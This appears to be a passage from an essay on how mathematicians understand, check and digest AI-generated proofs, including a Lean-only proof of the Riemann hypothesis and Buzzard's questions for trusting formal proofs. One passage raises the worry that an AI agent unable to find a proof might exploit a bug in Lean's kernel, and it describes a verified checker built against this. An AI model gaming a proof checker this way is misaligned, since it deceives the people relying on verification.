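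The best reply is that an explanation can be true of the subject even if it doesn't describe how the machine got its answer. Carrying the 1 correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, even if a machine added them another way. A proof is no worse because its author first guessed the theorem from a vague picture and worked out the argument later. The story about the pawn passes a test that doesn't depend on AlphaZero's inner workings, because the sacrifice loses if the pawn is put back on its original square. A player who knows this has learned something about chess.

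This works as long as people can test the explanation on the subject itself, by changing the case and seeing whether it still holds. If they can't, a simple explanation may only feed the illusion of explanatory depth. Suppose a program moves its queen away from the enemy king, and the move is explained as the start of a regrouping on the other side of the board. If the move really works because of a tactical detail twenty moves later, a player who regroups in the next similar position may well lose. Explanations can be tested the way Schut and colleagues tested teaching with puzzles, by checking whether people who have read them choose better moves in positions they haven't met before.

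The reply also doesn't help people judge when to trust the program. A teacher who sees a child carry the 1 can predict mistakes such as forgetting to carry, but it would be wrong to expect the same mistakes from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

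## AI proofs that mathematicians came to understand

Unlike a chess program's move, a proof consists of reasons, so experts can at least try to read one that an AI has written. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October number theorists had come to understand the proof of one of them, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

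### What the quasi-Riemann hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s can be a complex number, which is a point in a plane. Mathematicians extend the function to points where the sum itself makes no sense, and then ask where its value is zero. Some zeros are easy to find, and all the others lie in a vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these other zeros all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

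The zeros matter because they determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates the number of primes below x, and a zero with real part β adds an oscillation of size roughly x^β to the true count. If some zeros had real parts very close to 1, the estimate could be wrong by almost as much as x.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that no zero has a real part greater than some fixed number B, which is less than 1. OpenAI's proof gives B = 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetrical about the middle line, they all lie between 1/8 and 7/8 (*A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant*, 2026). For the count of primes up to 10¹⁶, the Riemann hypothesis limits the error to about 10⁸ and the new theorem limits it to about 10¹⁴, ignoring some smaller factors.

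That is a much weaker limit, but before October nobody had proved it for any value of B. Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, explains that the previously known zero-free regions narrow towards the line where the real part is 1 as they go higher up the strip. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that, in a sense, most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

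### One average, calculated twice

The proof depends on the Möbius function, μ(n). It is 0 if n is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. These values turn up when we divide 1 by the zeta function:

1/ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ − 1/5ˢ + 1/6ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

Wherever ζ(s) is zero, 1/ζ(s) is infinite, so there can't be a zero at any point where the plus and minus signs cancel well enough to keep this sum finite. The problem is then to show that the signs cancel. They do for small numbers (the first ten add up to −1), but they look random, which makes it hard to prove that they always will.

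Gauss sums provide a way to deal with the signs. A Gauss sum for a number c adds up one term for each possible remainder on division by c. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, works with the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi from the two-squares theorem. If c is not divisible by a square, the right kind of Gauss sum satisfies

(Gauss sum for c)² = μ(c) × N(c) × a simple factor

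where N(c) is the norm and the simple factor has size 1. The reason is that the square of the sum for c splits into the squares of the sums for its prime factors, and each prime factor supplies one minus sign. Three prime factors supply three minus signs, which is just how μ is defined.

Mathematicians know a lot about such Gauss sums because these sums appear as the coefficients of functions with an exact symmetry. The proof takes one average built from Gauss sums and calculates it in two ways. The first calculation uses the symmetry and shows that the average is small. The second shows that the same average is a sum of Möbius values plus some other terms, which are also small. So the Möbius values must nearly cancel.

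Liu's summary of the OpenAI proof also shows where the number 7/8 comes from. The two calculations balance when

B = 11/12 − ℓ/4

where ℓ measures the size of some extra prime factors that the second half of the proof introduces. With none of them, ℓ = 0 and B = 11/12. OpenAI chose ℓ = 1/6, which gives 7/8. A larger ℓ would be better, but some of the terms that have to be small then become too large. Liu raised ℓ from 0.16667 to about 0.16684, adjusted two other settings, and got B ≈ 0.874957. The paper bears the date 10 October, four days after the release, and also proves that no choice of settings can do better with the same estimates.

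Anyone who follows this can see that 7/8 has no special meaning and can guess how far the method might go. Since ℓ can't exceed 1, the formula never gives a B below 2/3, so a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis would need something else.

### Why experts could unpack it so quickly

The OpenAI proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it to Quanta as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł published a hundred-page paper on cubic Gauss sums in 2024, and the proof relies partly on techniques they pioneered.

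*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, lists the other parts that the proof reuses, including a function that Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson had studied decades earlier. A search found no earlier use of that function's symmetry to control Möbius sums, so that connection seems to have been what was new in the proof.

This made the experts' task much easier than that of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters had to learn concepts that nobody could name, while Dunn and Radziwiłł already had an intuition for the proof's concepts and needed to learn how they fitted together. A mathematician from another field might have needed years, so this case doesn't show that people can understand any AI proof in two weeks.

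It was also the result that people most wanted to understand. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". The rest of the release has drawn more criticism. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 results in 719 documents and complains that OpenAI did not properly credit the ideas it used. Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say the documents can be difficult to understand, and in *oai-math-revised* they invited students, professors and amateurs to help rewrite them.

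On the ability account, the best sign that people understand the proof would be that they can adapt it. There are many adaptations, and *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists five related papers from October alone. But AI contributed to several of them. Liu thanks OpenAI's Codex for helping to search for better bounds. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026), which Thorner posted with Dean Cureton on 12 October, proves a similar theorem for every number field, with B = 1 − 1/6000. A program called AxiomProver generated the proofs, and the paper's label on the site that hosts it is "Human understanding: some parts".

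Ji's paper, from November, is better evidence of understanding. OpenAI's proof uses a number system built from √−3, which Ji's paper replaces with the Gaussian integers. Ji came up with this change, an AI wrote the first version of the new proof, and Ji improved it. Someone who can tell which part of an argument to replace probably knows what that part does. The new result is weaker, with B = 599/600, but the aim was a shorter and more readable proof.

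### A tenth number that doesn't exist

Gaussian integers split into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. Other number systems are less well behaved. Among the numbers a + b√−5, for instance, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew nine values of d for which the number system built from √−d has only one way of factorising:

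1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67, 163.

He believed there were no others. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) uses this old problem to explore the new proofs.

In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there is at most one value beyond the nine already known. Their argument uses repulsion, meaning that a tenth value, if it existed, would rule out an eleventh. But repulsion puts no limit on how large the tenth could be, so no search could rule it out. Kurt Heegner did so in 1952 by a different method.

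The quasi-Riemann hypothesis gives a new way to limit the size of the tenth value, d. If d existed, a close relative of the zeta function would have a zero, called a Landau–Siegel zero, at a distance of roughly 1/√d from 1, so a larger d would put the zero closer to 1. OpenAI's theorem also covers these relatives and shows that none of them has a zero within 1/8 of 1, so d cannot be very large.

The limit on its size depends on the details of the proof. In 1976 Dorian Goldfeld's method gave a limit of e⁷⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and Joseph Oesterlé later reduced this to e⁵⁵, which has 24. Tao suggests having AI calculate the limit for each of the new proofs and digestions, because the work is tedious for people. Comparing the limits could show the advantages of arranging the argument one way rather than another. In his talk *Math 2.0* (2026), he recommends using AI tools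 in this sort of way, to help sustain mathematical understanding.

### A counterexample that came from nowhere

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to another by polynomial formulas. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) can be undone by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The conjecture was that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for over a century before the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions in the summer of 2026.

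Checking a counterexample of this kind takes two calculations. The first finds the Jacobian determinant, a single expression that combines the map's rates of change. If it is a constant other than zero, the map can be undone near every point. The second shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it can't be undone as a whole. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) writes that the counterexample is easy to verify by hand but that it's much harder to see where it came from.

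Length was no obstacle to understanding here. A reader could check the counterexample and still not see why it works, just as someone can check the algebra of the two-squares theorem and still wonder why 2abcd completes both squares. The two-squares theorem has a second proof, using norms, that explains this, but the counterexample had no such proof. Tao tried to supply an explanation in a July post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He uses "digestion" to mean the work mathematicians do to explain a result, simplify it and absorb it into their field.

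Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, is unimpressed because Tao disclosed that he was reporting thoughts an AI had generated. Weinreich compares this to a trick that lets a novice beat a grandmaster at chess. The novice plays two grandmasters at once and merely relays each one's moves to the other, but still wins one game unless both are drawn.

The comparison fits a person who passes on an explanation without understanding it. But the novice would be lost if one of the grandmasters left, whereas a mathematician who has followed an explanation can answer questions that the AI never considered. The source of an explanation doesn't determine whether a reader understands it. Students learn most of their mathematics from other people's explanations, and they can still understand it.

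Weinreich's stronger point is that most mathematicians understand a paper they wrote better than one they refereed. Weinreich thinks writing creates mental structures that reading does not. If so, people will retain less from reading a digestion of a proof than from writing one. This counts against leaving digestion to machines, but Ji's paper suggests that rewriting an AI's proof can be a way to digest it.

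### From a first proof to the right one

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, asks what mathematicians want when they solve a problem, and ends up with five stages:

1. Generate a proof.
2. Verify that it is correct.
3. Explain it clearly to other mathematicians.
4. Have the community digest the result, accept it and use it.
5. Make it canonical, so that it enters textbooks in its natural generality with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

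Only the first stage was ever an explicit goal. The others mostly followed because a person who had found a proof usually understood it and wanted to tell people about it. AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the rest, so Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them, which he calls "proof indigestion".

The order of the stages is also less fixed than it was. Fortnow (2026), in *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, observes that researchers now use the proof assistant Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written it up in a way that others can follow. In November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results from most to least digested, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis last.

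Tao's most surprising claim, about the third stage, is that a proof can be too well written to learn from. When people write up a proof, the parts that gave them trouble tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These traces, which Tao calls natural friction, show readers where to slow down and pass on some of a field's unwritten knowledge. AI tools tend to write too much about trivial steps and too little about interesting ones, and if someone then polishes the text until every step seems equally simple, it becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

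His evidence is his own experience as a frustrated young mathematician, and he reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain covered in the notes he made then. By struggling through such papers he came to understand how Bourgain thought, and in time he looked forward to them. He doesn't mention the many readers who presumably struggled with the same papers and gave up. Still, the idea is plausible, since readers who never have to stop have no occasion to find out that they have misunderstood.

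A later author can add the missing warnings. Liu, for example, points out in a summary that readers can't skip the first half of OpenAI's proof, which gives the weaker bound of 11/12, because one of the estimates in the second half depends on that bound. The first half looks like a warm-up for the better bound, so a reader could easily miss this in a text that presents everything in the same tone.

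Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting one. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) similarly proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that new proofs have earned in the past. Weinreich doubts that this will work, because checking many AI papers sounds boring rather than prestigious. Weinreich may be right about checking, but explaining where the Jacobian counterexample came from is a more attractive job.

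Tao suggests, as a rule of thumb, that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would count a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a machine has verified it. Paul Teller, who insisted in the debate over the four-colour theorem that a proof is distinct from people's grasp of it, would surely have objected to the word "incomplete". But Tao, much like Thurston, is concerned with what a proof contributes to mathematics.

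### Understanding a different proof from the one checked

Readers of an AI proof often have two texts, one in English for people and one in Lean for a computer to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the argument in the English text can differ from the one the computer checked, although readers may assume they are the same.

In one small example, the theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. OpenAI's GPT-6 was given a bad proof, which claimed that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. Both claims are false. At x = 0, the factor x − 1 is negative and the product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 returned a valid proof, because it had used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. Lean accepted the proof, and the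 theorem is true, but the argument in English is still wrong.

An AI's Lean translation can differ from the English proof because the AI revises its attempt until Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepts it as a proof of the theorem. The kernel has no access to the English version, so it will accept a valid proof whether the AI translated the original argument, repaired it or replaced it. If the English proof contains a mistake, the AI can only succeed by departing from it.

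Bastounis and colleagues next discuss a much longer proof, OpenAI's September 2026 solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest and reaches unlimited speed in a finite time, although its energy stays bounded. The written proof is more than 120 pages long and comes with a version in Lean.

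The written and Lean versions differ in at least two places. One is a lemma that uses bounds on a starting function to bound the solution of a certain equation. To control a given number of derivatives of the solution, the written lemma requires control of four more derivatives of the starting function, while the closest Lean version requires five more. The other is a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean proof reaches a different bound by a substantially different argument, and neither version can simply replace the other.

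Neither difference casts doubt on the theorem. The Lean proof establishes it using the weaker lemma, so the stronger one isn't essential. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They argue that the Lean proof is not evidence for or against the written one, and that people should therefore referee the written version as they would any other paper.

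A reader can check part of the first difference by hand. The written proof adds up a term of about 1/r³ for each point of a flat grid, where r is the point's distance from the centre. The number of points at about distance r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about 1/r². The sum of 1/r² over all distances is finite, as the lemma needs. The written step therefore seems to be fine, but we know this from following the argument, not from a check by the kernel.

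Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical English is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That doesn't rule out resolving them in particular cases. No program can decide for every program whether it will stop, but programmers often prove that particular programs do. Similarly, a person can often confirm that a particular Lean proof follows a particular paper, though the comparison is slow and delicate.

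DeDeo and Duede (2026) had identified the general difficulty in March, in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*. They argue that a formal proof corresponds to an ordinary one only if it adequately represents the original theorem and tracks the steps of the original proof. The Navier–Stokes proof in Lean fails the second condition in the two places where it takes a different route.

Someone who wants to know only whether a fluid can reach unlimited speed can rely on the Lean proof, provided that the theorem has been stated correctly in Lean, but someone who wants to know why will read the written version, which no machine has checked. If the written version contains a gap, the reader could learn the mistake and repeat it in the next problem, believing that Lean had checked the argument. The quasi-Riemann proof also has a Lean version, but Dunn, Radziwiłł and their colleagues knew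 the techniques well enough to judge the written steps themselves, without relying on Lean.

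## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked before anyone understood it

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only in Lean, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof was available in both English and Lean. By the next day Lean's maintainers were certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain all of it.

### A theorem people can picture

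The Riemann hypothesis, as the Clay Mathematics Institute states it, is that all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The institute offered a million dollars for a proof.

The sum that defines the function runs over all the whole numbers, so it isn't clear at first what it has to do with primes. Leonhard Euler found the connection in the eighteenth century. The same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

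ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 7⁻ˢ) × …

This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. At s = 2, the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 multiply to about 1.595, and all the primes together give π²/6, or about 1.645.

The hypothesis can even be drawn. For *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Casey Dunn (2026) had an AI model build interactive pictures for beginners. In one of them, s climbs a vertical line while ζ(s) traces a curve in a second plane. When the line has real part 1/2, the curve repeatedly loops through zero. According to the hypothesis, the curve never passes through zero for any other vertical line in the strip where the non-obvious zeros lie.

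### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude's help. It is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

The files also prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function with different weights on the terms. One of them is

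1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

and its zeros determine how evenly the odd primes split between those one above a multiple of 4 and those one below. As *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, points out, two short files contain everything that Alpöge claims to have proved. The other 175,185 support them.

Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and would be unreadable "slop", and news reports repeated the figure. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted three days later that the figure was a joke, and puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Even that version would have explained the proof poorly. As an example of its style, Alpöge gave a proof that begins by observing that a number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2.

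### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained what it takes to trust a Lean proof written by an AI. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions:

1. Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a fault in the kernel?

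A person has to judge what the statement means. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

Such mistakes can be hard to find. A company called Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem.

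The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because its statement was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, where experts had examined it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the statement. In words, it is:

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function ζ(s), other than the negative even integers, has real part 1/2.

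Since n starts at 0, the second condition excludes the "obvious" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the statement excludes that point too. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, which is easier because Mathlib contains proofs of familiar facts about the function, such as that it equals the usual sum wherever that sum converges.

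A computer compiles the code, but it has to be a powerful one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code by 21 November.

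Code that compiles can still prove the wrong theorem. Suppose one of the 175,187 files replaced the zeta function with a function that always equals 1. That function has no zeros, so the hypothesis would be trivially true of it, and the theorem would look the same on the screen. To rule this out, volunteers put the statement into a separate file that uses only Mathlib and none of Alpöge's code. Two independent programs then showed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. Someone could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an extra assumption, but Sutherland found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

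The remaining worry was that the kernel might have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other programs that check Lean proofs. Some wondered if an AI agent that couldn't find a proof might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner has never seen an agent do this unasked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, to address the concern. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

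The version of con-leche supplied with Lean at the time could not check Alpöge's proof because it could not handle one kind of definition in it. The latest version accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine. Lean's own kernel and several checkers written by other people in different programming languages also accepted it. An error would have to get past all of them, and it's hard to see how it could.

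The machines therefore answered every question except what the statement means, which people had settled before Alpöge's proof. None of the four questions is about why the theorem is true.

### The argument in outline

Bartosz Naskręcki mapped the proof almost immediately, and the map's record of the checks dates from the evening of 20 November. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. The hard part gives an upper bound for a certain sum over the primes. The rest deduces the hypothesis from that bound by fairly well understood methods.

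The sum runs over the prime powers n up to some number y: 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on. If n is a power of the prime p, it contributes

log p × (y/n − 1)

where log is the natural logarithm. A smooth formula estimates the total:

y log y − (1 + γ)y, with γ ≈ 0.577

At y = 10 the sum is about 9.11 and the formula gives 7.25, a difference of 1.86. Of this, 1.84 is the constant log 2π. Nearly all of the remaining 0.02 comes from the non-obvious zeros of the zeta function, each of which adds a wave. If all these zeros are on the middle line, the waves add up to at most about 0.046 × √y, which is 0.15 at y = 10.

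A zero further to the right, with real part 0.7, would produce a wave that grows roughly like y^0.7, which eventually becomes much larger than √y. So a proof that the sum always stays below a bound only slightly larger than √y would rule out such a zero.

Alpöge's proof requires less than that. The ceiling only has to hold throughout windows that run from some number Y to Y^1.5, as long as such windows occur arbitrarily far out. In the window from 10,000 to 1,000,000, for example, the wave from the lowest zero of the zeta function goes up and down about ten times. The proof doesn't need a floor either, because a wave that goes down also comes back up. Other waves might hide the growing one for a while, so the proof applies a transform that separates the contributions of different zeros.

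This rules out zeros to the right of the middle line. Since the zeros are symmetrical about that line, there are none to the left either. (The actual proof combines sums for the zeta function and its relatives, but the reasoning is similar.)

The difficult part is proving the ceiling. Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found an elementary way to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 60 has at most 60 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts five times, there can be at most 12 solutions. This is only an upper limit, like the ceiling in the new proof.

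Doing the same with whole numbers is hard because they have no rate of change. We can tell that x = 2 is a repeated zero of the polynomial (x − 2)³ because the polynomial's rate of change is also zero there. The new proof replaces repeated zeros with chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another, and each lift in the chain acts like one repetition of a zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea that the chain should have about √X lifts for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need about a thousand. He expects other mathematicians to find this astonishing.

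The proof derives an upper bound from the chains using Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of equations as matrices, and several other parts of modern number theory. According to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (reported in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### Who understands which part

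People best understand the part of the proof that derives the hypothesis from the ceiling. Naskręcki's project had the kernel check this part separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. A specialist in the distribution of primes could probably follow it without much trouble.

On 21 November, Michael Rubinstein posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 164-page study guide to the proof for the zeta function alone. He posted a 265-page second version the next day. He wrote the guide with three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling and two other estimates, and it derives those two estimates from published theorems. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

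The guide reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the hypotheses mark only where Rubinstein's explanation is unfinished. A mathematician can now try to prove one of them without working through 17 million lines of code.

Tao took some comfort in the proof having a human author who can help people digest it. Alpöge can explain the strategy and where it came from. He found much of it himself in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards the right analogy. But he says Claude then left him far behind, and that he has little mastery of some of the theory it used. His summary of those parts paraphrases an AI's, and he warns that it might make no sense. He plans to study the argument and write it up properly.

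Specialists in that theory have started to look at the proof. The number theorist Jack Thorne, who spoke in Cambridge on 1 December, works on Galois representations, so he is much better placed than most to judge the difficult part. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre.

The variety of subjects seems to be a large part of the problem. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador isn't a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically by the names of files and results, so the figures are rough, but they agree with what Nuccio said.

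Zador adds that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, the proof differs from AlphaZero's chess, where nobody had words for the concepts. Nearly every concept in the Riemann proof is probably one that somebody has a good intuition for, but no single person has an intuition for all of them. The quasi-Riemann proof was easier in this respect because a few experts on Gauss sums already knew the techniques it combined. A group of specialists may understand the proof of the full hypothesis long before any one of them does.

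### Whether it counts as a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have always been intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp the ideas in them and pass them on. They say this matters because a proof gives people "non-testimonial reasons" to believe a theorem: anyone with enough training can in principle check it without trusting somebody else. Mathematicians cannot check 17 million lines of code this way.

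On the common view, an ordinary proof stands in for a formal one, so the formal proof is the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of machine-made proofs gives mathematicians a reason to reconsider this ideal and ask what they want from proofs.

They are right that nearly everyone who believes the Riemann hypothesis today does so because they trust another person or a program. It is less clear that this is special to proofs by AI. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians constantly rely on colleagues for results outside their own field, and very few people have checked the whole classification of finite simple groups. Someone with a suitable computer can also run con-leche on Alpöge's proof in a few minutes, and then has to trust the program but not a colleague.

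On the same day, 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had set out to prove the same theorem without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later several people had written to Vakil about problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft is intelligible and shareable, but it still needs checking, because it proves nothing if the problems are real and nobody can repair them. De Toffoli and Duede would agree, since they don't claim that being intelligible is enough.

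Under their definition, the Riemann hypothesis would also, oddly, count as proved only from the day Rubinstein or someone else finishes a readable account, even though mathematicians could safely rely on it from November 2026. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this and reply that knowing a theorem is true is different from having a proof of it. In that case, they disagree with the Lean and Mathlib communities mainly about the meaning of the word "proof". Those communities end their statement by looking forward to the work that will explain the new ideas.

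Calling the triumph "empty" is harder to defend. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those are now theorems, as are many that assumed the generalised version. For example, Gary Miller showed in 1976 how to test whether a number n is prime by running a quick calculation with a series of smaller numbers. A later version by Eric Bach uses the numbers up to 2(log n)², or about 106,000 of them for a hundred-digit n. Both versions relied on the generalised hypothesis to guarantee that the test never mistakes a composite number for a prime. The test now has that guarantee, and a programmer can use it without knowing anything about theta lifts.

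On the ability account, this is a gain in what people can do with the theorem. Most number theorists were hoping for the ability to find similar proofs, which it doesn't give them.

### A version two hundred times shorter

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. According to Rubinstein, it rewrites the original and comes in two editions, of about 76,000 and 300,000 lines. By the next day, six kernels had accepted the shorter edition.

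At ten seconds a line, reading the original would take a person about 16 years of eight-hour days, while the 76,000-line version would take less than a month. That version is only slightly longer than Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. Alpöge had said that he expected huge simplifications, probably at once, and had bet correctly that most of his code was unnecessary.

So the original proof was long mostly because of how Alpöge and Claude wrote it. This wasn't obvious beforehand, since nobody has found a way to avoid the long lists of cases in the four-colour theorem, and the Riemann proof might have been the same. It now looks more like a very difficult proof of ordinary size, which gives people a better chance of understanding it.

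But a shorter proof is not always easier to understand. A novel compressed into a zip file takes up less space and loses nothing, but nobody can read it. Sernau's edition for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because people need explanations and intermediate steps that a kernel doesn't need. Rubinstein's guide also grew by a hundred pages in a day as he explained more of the argument.

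Zador argues that people feel they understand something when they have a theory small enough to run in their heads. Wilkenfeld also requires that a person be able to generate the rest from the compact version, as the norms generate the two-squares formula. Nobody has shown that they could recover Sernau's 76,000 lines from a short list of ideas. Because Claude helped with the rewriting, we can't infer from the discovery of what to cut how much any person knows about the parts that remain.

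According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge is more optimistic, but both could be right. Machines can remove repetition from a proof in days, because a kernel immediately rejects the proof if they remove too much. No program checks as clearly whether a mathematician has grasped an idea, so understanding is likely to take longer. AI may speed that up too, and Rubinstein's guide, written in two days, suggests that Aaronson's estimate could be too cautious.

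A good test of whether someone understands the proof is whether they can point to the step that fails for a function Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. The function is a sum much like the zeta function and has the same kind of symmetry about the middle line, but infinitely many of its zeros lie off that line, so the Riemann hypothesis is false for it. Any correct proof must therefore use something about the zeta function that isn't true of this one.

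From the outline, a reader can partly understand why the theorem needs primes. Davenport and Heilbronn's function has no product over the primes like Euler's, so it has no matching sum over prime powers to bound. To explain why the bound holds for the primes, the reader would have to understand the chains of theta lifts, which Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses leave open.

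## Boolos's inference and whether some explanations are beyond any human

Luke Sernau's rewrite made the Riemann proof about two hundred times shorter. The logician George Boolos had described a far more extreme case in *A Curious Inference* (1987). The long version of his argument has more symbols than the universe has atoms, so nobody could write it out, but the short version takes about a page.

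Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, gives the argument in bare logical symbols. It is easier to follow as an argument about the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Three premises define a function f of two numbers:

1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

Two more concern a property D, and it doesn't matter which property this is:

4. The number 1 has D.
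5. If a number has D, the next number has it too.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

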